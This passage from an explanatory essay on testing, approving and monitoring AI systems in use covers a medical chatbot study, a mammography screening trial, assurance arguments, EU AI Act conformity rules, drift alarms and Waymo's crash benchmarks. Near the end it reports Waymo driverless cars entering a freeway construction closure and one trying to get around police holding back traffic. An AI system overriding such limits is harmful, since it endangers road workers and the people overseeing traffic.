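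Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions.

The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. First, people left out symptoms, which partly explains why the models named a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the person added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Second, participants could hardly tell which of the models' suggestions were correct. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and about a third were correct. In one extreme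 case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The tests without human participants did not predict this result. The models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20%. When language models played the patients, they named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios.

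The study ran in the autumn of 2024. Today's models are much more capable and may be better at asking for missing symptoms, so the 34.5% figure is weak evidence about current products. The participants also weren't ill, and someone in real pain might describe it in more detail or in less. Still, a high score without users is not evidence of a good result with them. A more realistic simulated patient might bring test results closer to results in use, but someone would have to check it against real people first.

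### The Swedish screening trial

In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI system sorted mammograms into those read by one radiologist and those read by two. Early results showed that this method found more cancers with less reading, but did not show whether it missed dangerous tumours. The best check is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening round.

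Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the final results for 105,915 women:

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial had to show that the interval cancer rate was no more than 20% higher with AI than without it. It passed narrowly, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced fewer missed cancers with AI, but the difference (82 with AI and 93 without) could easily be chance (p = 0.41).

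The gain in sensitivity is statistically clearer but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Some of the other 1.2 would probably have been found at the next screening, perhaps still in time. Others might never have caused harm, and treating them would harm the women without benefit. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's three main analyses measured such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

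Even so, this is a favourable result from real use. Specificity stayed the same although radiologists had far less to read, and there is no sign that more dangerous cancers were missed.

### What separates the three cases

In the Swedish trial, the AI system received the same kind of input in use as in tests, a mammogram taken by trained staff. Bean's participants, however, had to decide which symptoms to mention, and the first sepsis model relied partly on orders that doctors placed only after they suspected sepsis. The radiologists also had a defined task and the training to judge what the system marked, whereas most laypeople cannot choose between three diagnoses.

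The Swedish researchers tested the software, threshold and readers together on patients before regions adopted the system. By contrast, hundreds of American hospitals had installed the sepsis model before anyone published a thorough outside check of it.

The three studies differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. Accuracy also varies within breast screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies of AI reading mammograms on its own. The average area under the curve was 0.89, but a new study would be expected to fall anywhere between 0.73 and 0.96. Neither the year of publication nor an artificially high share of cancers in the test explained the spread. Kristina Lång, who led the Swedish trial, told Lund University that the bar for getting started is rather low, since in principle a clinic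 only has to connect the software to its existing IT systems. Given the spread in accuracy, a clinic should first test the software on its own mammograms.

### Robustness testing

Testers can anticipate some of the changes by making them on purpose. A robustness test compares a component's performance on ordinary inputs with its performance on altered ones. Suppose the train's detector misses 0.1% of people in clear images. Testers replay the same encounters with simulated rain, low sun and a dirty lens, and the miss rate rises to 2% with the dirty lens. If the lens is dirty 5% of the time, this adds about 0.1 percentage points to the overall miss rate, roughly doubling it, so the railway needs a lens wiper more than a better model.

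The pass rule should limit both the miss rate under the altered conditions and the increase in that rate. A detector whose miss rate rises from 2% to 2.1% is more stable than one whose miss rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, but it misses seven times as many people under the altered conditions.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires robustness without defining it. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that the word means nothing until someone specifies which aspect of performance must remain stable and against which changes. For example, a children's video filter must keep blocking harmful clips, even if it also blocks some harmless ones. A shop may want its shoplifting detector to keep finding thieves even if false alarms increase. The changes worth testing depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

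Two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images tested for different dangers. One, on kidney cancer in tissue slides, tested six kinds of deliberate attack, in which someone alters an image slightly to fool the network. The other, on tuberculosis, trained a network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both studies could report that they had tested robustness, but a hospital could learn nothing from either one about the danger the other tested.

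The example supports the claim that "robust" is meaningless without context, but it doesn't show that each study chose the right test. A hospital buying the kidney classifier would probably worry more about a new slide scanner than about an attacker. This strengthens the case for the paper's proposal, in which general standards set out common principles and a further standard for each field lists the changes to test. The European standards bodies would also maintain a collection of recommended methods that providers could add to. Providers' contributions would keep the collection current, but providers have an interest in recommending tests that their products pass. It is easier to agree on which changes to test than on how large a drop in performance to tolerate.

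Like simulation, robustness tests cover only changes that somebody thought of, and no altered image will reveal that patients leave out symptoms.

### From stored data to a randomised trial

Evidence about performance in use can be built up in four steps, each closer to real use and more expensive than the last.

Testing starts with stored data. The British mammography study used data from 50,000 women whose later diagnoses were already known, so the AI's mistakes could not harm them. Researchers can use a study like this to reject a bad system quickly and to compare thresholds. But it cannot show how radiologists would react to the system, and it has no biopsies from women whom only the AI would have flagged.

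In silent running, the system works on live cases alongside current practice, but nobody sees its output. This reveals missing data, the current prevalence and the number of alarms staff would have to handle. It also prevents the alarms from influencing the reference answers. A railway can do the same with a detector on trains that still have drivers. Silent running is harder to arrange once people depend on the system. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of the sepsis model silently, but the hospitals already relied on the alarms. Silent running also needs a rule for when to reveal an output, since few people would accept leaving a probable cancer untreated for the sake of a study. It does not show how people would act on the output.

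Supervised use brings in staff, who see the output but remain responsible, and keeps the old safeguards in place. The hospital can now count how often staff follow, ignore or overrule the system, but it still can't tell whether the AI has made patients better off, since a new scanner or better-trained staff may have arrived in the same year. Ciurescu and colleagues found that AI raised cancer detection by 22% in five non-randomised studies (95% interval 8% to 37%) and by 13% in three randomised or paired trials (from 17% lower to 55% higher). They suspect that other differences between the groups inflated the first figure. They may be right, but the two intervals overlap too much for the data to settle it, and the Swedish trial alone found an increase of 29%.

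A randomised trial removes this doubt because it assigns the AI at random. If the same doctors treat both groups, randomising whole wards or hospitals is better, because it keeps habits learned with the AI from spreading to the comparison group. A trial can begin cautiously. According to Sánchez, the Swedish researchers first checked, after 80,033 women, that detection had not fallen.

Such trials are slow and need many participants. The Swedish trial enrolled its first participant in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026. By then, a supplier may well be selling a newer version of the system. The trial needed almost 106,000 women to compare 82 interval cancers in one group with 93 in the other. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England began a larger trial in November 2026, which will involve nearly 700,000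 women over three years and cost £10 million.

No practicable trial would be large enough to measure harm as rare as a serious train collision. A railway could still use a trial to compare the number of needless emergency stops or the distance at which trains begin to brake. To assess the risk of collisions, it has to rely on staged encounters, silent running and close observation once the trains are in service.

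## Deciding on approval and checking performance in use

Staged encounters, silent running and trials each provide part of the evidence on a component, but no formula turns that evidence into an approval decision. Safety engineers combine it in an assurance argument, or safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. They start with one broad claim and divide it into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. ISO/PAS 8800, the technical document on AI safety in cars, requires such an argument.

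### An argument for a traffic sign detector

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for BSI, the British standards body. The component finds traffic signs in camera images for a self-driving car on British roads. An analysis of the whole car first fixes how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. Three requirements for the component follow:

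- It must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the images taken within 80 m of the sign.
- It may report a stop sign that is not there in at most 1% of images (the sensible reading of an ambiguous sentence).
- It must place the sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

Hawkins then replaces all three with a single score for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The model must also reach this score in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden.

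The top claim is that the component meets its safety requirements on the roads and in the weather for which the car is approved. In outline, the argument looks like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt left |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements are strict enough | Analysis of missed signs, image rate and braking distance | With gentle braking (3 m/s²), 80 m is enough only up to about 79 km/h |
| The data suit the task | About 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, trained labellers, spot checks | German roads, a different camera, partly synthetic weather |
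| The model performs well enough | A score of 0.90 or more on images chosen by people outside the development team | The score can hide too many misses |
| It copes with fog | The score stays at 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5 | The haze is artificial, with no measurement of human drivers for comparison |
| Other parts of the car catch remaining errors | Software rejects poor images and combines several images with other information | The evidence has to come from tests of the whole car |

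There are serious doubts about the data. The developers removed German signs that Britain does not use, but this does not supply the British signs that Germany lacks. The requirements also call for samples of every viable combination of conditions. The listed levels of rain, fog, glare, light, damage and obstruction give up to 1,728 combinations. Across all of these, 52,000 images would average about 30 per combination, which is less than one for each of the 43 types of sign.

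A model can pass on average precision and still break the requirement to find signs in 95% of images. Suppose it finds 90% of stop signs without a single false alarm and never finds the other 10%, whatever the threshold. Its average precision is exactly 0.90, so it passes. Hawkins notes that developers have to justify the step from the three requirements to the score. This example shows that a score of 0.90 is not enough to justify it.

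### Why a passed test supports only one branch

Raising the model's score from 0.90 to 0.97 would strengthen the claim about performance but not the other four claims. For example, the images would still be from Germany, and the car's stopping distance would be the same.

Suppose an assessor has 95% confidence in each of the five claims. The doubts can add up to 25%, which guarantees only 75% confidence that all five hold. A much larger accuracy test that raised confidence in the performance claim to 99.9% would raise this to about 80%. Any further money would be better spent on evidence for the other claims, such as a few weeks of filming in British rain.

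Bloomfield and colleagues call a reason for doubt a "defeater". Some defeaters are evidence that a claim is false, such as a film of the detector missing a sign in fog. Others are reasons to distrust the evidence for the claim, such as all the test fog having come from software. This second kind is easier to forget because no test result has gone wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues' templates list such doubts beside the claims, including the doubt that the metrics may not measure safety at all. The developer then has to answer each doubt or accept it openly. A doubt that nobody can remove may become an operating limit, such as a ban on driving in thick fog.

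The main danger of assurance arguments is that the people who write them usually want approval. After a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard. The people who prepared the safety case had largely assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe. This is a reason to have someone else look for flaws in the argument, preferably someone with no stake in the launch date.

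### Who judges

Under the AI Act, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain, most providers may judge their own compliance. The exceptions include several of the components discussed so far:

| System | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Most uses in Annex III, such as software that ranks job applicants | The provider |
| Face recognition that picks people out of a crowd | The provider or a notified body, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
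| Skin-cancer classifier that needs outside assessment | A notified body under medical device law, which also checks the AI requirements |
| Person detector that halts a robot arm | Whoever the Machinery Regulation requires |

The European Commission's *Article 43* makes the choice of approval route for face recognition depend on standards, which do not yet cover accuracy. If no standard covers it before December 2027, providers of these systems will need a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for the task. They may choose which one, unless the system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities. In that case, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, according to the article's text as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal. For machinery, EUROGIP expects that manufacturers will not need a separate assessment under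 the AI Act.

Besides reading the provider's report, a notified body assessing a medical classifier can inspect the training and test data, demand further evidence or run its own tests. It can also get access to the model if other means are not enough. Finding people who can do this work is difficult. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, notified bodies for existing product laws may also check the AI requirements if they have already shown that they meet certain conditions. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the requirements start to apply to their products. New codes will show which AI technologies each body is competent to assess.

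Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* ("homologation" means official approval of a product type), propose using assurance arguments to link testing to conformity assessment. They argue that an assessor could check one claim at a time, without retesting the complete system, if the claims are precise and the evidence is traceable. Neither the AI Act nor the Machinery Regulation requires an assurance argument.

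Their best example is a test in which a sensor must detect a black cylinder. For a conventional sensor, the cylinder is a reasonable substitute for a dark object such as a leg, but a neural network can learn to detect that exact cylinder and still miss legs. They suggest that the certifying authority could build its own representative test data and keep it secret.

The proposal would probably improve assessments, mainly by requiring providers to explain what each test result proves. It would still require competent assessors, since a well-written argument can make weak evidence look strong. Locherer and colleagues also concede that small companies may struggle to pay for the process. A template for common components that already lists the usual doubts would reduce the cost and make omissions easier to spot.

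### Declared accuracy as a benchmark

After approval, inspectors can check the accuracy figure in the instructions for use. Frohnapfel and colleagues point out that lawmakers can enforce performance only if authorities can verify what providers declare.

Suppose a provider declares that its classifier finds 95% of melanomas. An inspector collects 200 confirmed melanomas from hospitals and finds that the classifier missed 20, which is a sensitivity of 90%. If the declared figure were true, the chance of 20 or more misses would be well under 1%, so the provider needs to explain the discrepancy. With only 20 melanomas and 2 misses, the observed sensitivity would also be 90%, but a classifier that met its declared level would do this badly about a quarter of the time. Inspectors therefore need to pool cases from several hospitals.

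A provider can protect itself by declaring an accuracy of only 85%. Competition discourages this, but an inspector still needs a way to judge whether the declared level is high enough. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025) proposes the average accuracy of people as a minimum, or that of conventional technology if it is commonly used and better. One outstanding AI product should not immediately make all its competitors unacceptable. The proposed minimum is a workable starting point, but it would be far too lenient for passport checks, where officers accepted 14% of impostors in the Sydney experiment.

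Reviewers can find some faults without new measurements. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes a tool for finding compliance gaps, lists metrics without an acceptance limit, tests done only in the laboratory, and good test procedures with no monitoring afterwards. It also rightly counts "better than baseline" as a missing limit, because the baseline may be very poor.

### Monitoring and incident reports

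Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse performance data for as long as a system is in use. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes the aim as checking that the system still meets the Act's requirements, partly with information from deployers. Providers must include their monitoring plan in the technical documentation. The Commission was originally supposed to prescribe a template for the plan, but the 2026 amendment instead calls for guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

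The plan should specify what happens after a bad result. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the documentation duties into questions, such as how the plan detects drift and how a finding triggers a correction. A chart would not answer the second question if nobody had the authority to act on it.

Article 73 separately requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. Hannes Snellman's *Post-market monitoring, information sharing, market surveillance* lists what counts as a serious incident, including deaths, serious damage to health and serious damage to property or the environment. Providers normally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, or 10 days if someone died. For medical devices, providers mostly follow the reporting rules in medical device law instead.

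Incident reports reveal new kinds of failure but are a poor measure of accuracy. Ten reports could come from a thousand uses or ten million, and a near miss on a railway produces no report if nobody is hurt. CERRE therefore wants providers and deployers to exchange less serious observations too, such as a change in lighting that affects a camera. Providers would then update the instructions for all users.

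It is unclear when these duties begin for AI in regulated products. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, they began on 2 August 2026, because the amendment postponed only other parts of the Act. But the rules that define these systems as high-risk, and the accuracy requirements that monitoring is supposed to check, do not apply until August 2028. A cautious provider will start monitoring early anyway, since it needs a record of normal performance to recognise a change.

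### Alarm limits for drift

A monitoring plan needs a limit at which somebody investigates. Suppose hospitals confirm 100 melanomas a month, and a classifier normally misses 5% of them. The following limits differ in how often they raise a false alarm and how quickly they reveal that the miss rate has doubled to 10%:

| Misses in a month that trigger an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice a doubling |
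|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 months | 1.3 months |
| 10 | 3 years | 1.8 months |
| 12 | 19 years | 3.4 months |

The middle row is a sensible choice for when to start an investigation. A hospital could add a higher limit at which it stops using the classifier without waiting for an explanation. These times begin only when the diagnoses are known. If the diagnoses take a year, the hospital also needs earlier warning signs, such as a rise in blurred photographs.

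This method fails for a train that encounters a person once in 1,000 hours, because years may pass without a miss to count. The railway can instead monitor how far away the detector first finds people and animals. If the typical distance falls from 400 m to 300 m, something is wrong even if every train stopped in time.

Locherer and colleagues recommend indicators that check a specific assumption in the assurance argument instead of general performance. Their example is an alarm that triggers when a person detector misses someone in five successive images. If the detector misses 10% of images and the misses are independent, such a run should occur about once in 100,000 images of people. Ten runs in the first 100,000 images would refute the assumption of independence, possibly before anyone is hurt. However, the software can recognise a run of misses only if it detects the person before or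 after it. Finding people it never detected requires a second sensor or someone to review the recordings.

### Approving updates in advance

Monitoring is of little use if every correction needs a new approval that takes a year. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets manufacturers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan with their application. Its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), divides the plan into three parts:

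1. A description of the planned changes, specific enough for the FDA to assess.
2. A protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass limits, and how the update reaches users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. A plan for a skin-cancer classifier might allow retraining for a new camera. The manufacturer could replace the old version only if the retrained one missed no more than 20 of 300 new melanomas, which would demonstrate a sensitivity above 90% with 95% confidence.

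The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that continue to learn. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the first assessment do not count as a "substantial modification", so they do not require a new assessment. The Commission plans to issue guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification, according to a document on IPEX, the information exchange of the EU's parliaments.

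Such plans can make devices safer, because they let a manufacturer repair a fault within weeks of finding it. As with any repeated test, each update must still meet the original pass limit on fresh data, with a cap on the number of attempts. A plan cannot cover a change nobody foresaw, such as using the classifier on children.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Human review can also decrease in planned steps. A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the system may choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review the decisions after the prescriptions are issued, and then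 they check a weekly sample.

If the system makes no errors with 100 patients, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3%. This is weak evidence of high accuracy, because a system that made a mistake with 1 patient in 100 would still have a 37% chance of completing the first stage without an error. After 500 cases without an error, the upper limit falls to 0.6%, but in the later cases the patient may already be using the wrong cream when the physician notices a mistake.

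Accuracy is harder to verify for rare groups of patients than for patients on average. For example, doctors advise against some acne creams during pregnancy. If 2% of patients were pregnant, the first 500 would include about ten of them, and even if all ten decisions were correct, the error rate for pregnant patients could still be as high as 26%. It would be better to test such cases separately with invented patients, or to permanently require a physician to approve each one.

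The size of the weekly sample has to suit the number of prescriptions. Suppose the system treats 200 patients a week and makes errors with 1% of them, and a physician reviews 20. The system makes two errors a week, and the physician sees about one every five weeks. If the service grows to 2,000 patients a week and the sample stays at 20, the system makes 20 errors a week, but the physician still sees only about one every five weeks.

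The staged design seems reasonable here, mainly because the short list of treatments limits the harm. The same schedule would be reckless for blood thinners, where a 3% error rate could kill people. Patient numbers alone are also a poor reason to move to the next stage. A schedule should state how many errors, and how severe, would send the system back to the previous stage.

### How Waymo's human benchmark works

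Waymo's driverless taxis have a far longer record. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans…* (2026), Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026.

Nobody drove the same miles in the same traffic for comparison, so the human figure is an estimate. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, show how Waymo's researchers build it:

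1. They count police-reported crashes of ordinary cars in the areas where Waymo operates.
2. They divide them by the miles that people drive there.
3. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most.
4. They add an allowance for injury crashes that never reach the police, about 32% by a federal estimate.

They then compare this with the crashes that Waymo has to report to the federal road safety agency.

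The allowance for unreported crashes is fair in principle, because Waymo has to report minor crashes that two human drivers might settle between themselves. Critics could easily object to it, though, because it raises the estimated crash rate for human drivers. If the latest figure of 82% includes the same allowance, removing it would lower the figure to about 74%. Waymo's advantage would disappear entirely only if the human benchmark were more than five times the true rate.

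Critics can also object that Waymo analyses its own record. Insurance claims offer a partial check because they do not depend on police reports. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024) used claims data from the insurer Swiss Re and found 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo employees also took part in that study, so an independent replication would still be valuable.

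Deciding which human driver to compare against is harder. The benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers, whereas British law refers to a competent and careful one. Scanlon and colleagues (2022), also at Waymo, simulated 16 fatal collisions, replacing the driver who had to react with either Waymo's software or a model of an always attentive human. The software avoided 12 collisions and the human model avoided 10. A difference of two is far too small to prove that the software is better than a careful driver.

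The data also don't allow a reliable comparison of deaths, because at the 2013 American rate human drivers would have had only about three fatal crashes in 270 million miles. Still, these objections don't come close to overturning the strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries than average drivers on the streets the cars mostly use.

### Why a good average did not settle the freeway question

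On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reports that several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By 30 November it had issued two safety recalls, one of them still without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). A US recall can be a software update and does not necessarily take cars off the road.

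These events do not contradict the 82% reduction, because a car that drives into a closure and hits nobody does not add to the count of injury crashes. The average can also hide a weakness on one type of road. If human drivers would have had 5% of their injury crashes on freeways, an 86% reduction on other roads and no reduction on freeways would still produce an overall reduction of 82%. The study of 56.7 million miles covered only ordinary streets, so it provided no evidence about freeways.

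One objection to barring the cars is that passengers would go back to human drivers, who may crash more often. That would be a strong argument against banning all driverless rides, since the evidence for city streets is good. It is weaker for freeways, where the record is shorter and road workers on foot could be in the path of a fast car. Many cars could also make the same mistake at the next closure.

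Restricting the operating conditions therefore seems better than ignoring the incidents or revoking the whole approval, provided Waymo knows what it must show to have the restriction lifted. A regulator could require about 300 staged closures with different layouts, signs and police positions. If no car entered any of them, the regulator could be 95% confident that the failure rate in such closures is below 1%. Whether 1% is low enough depends on how often the cars encounter closures and how many people are working behind the cones.
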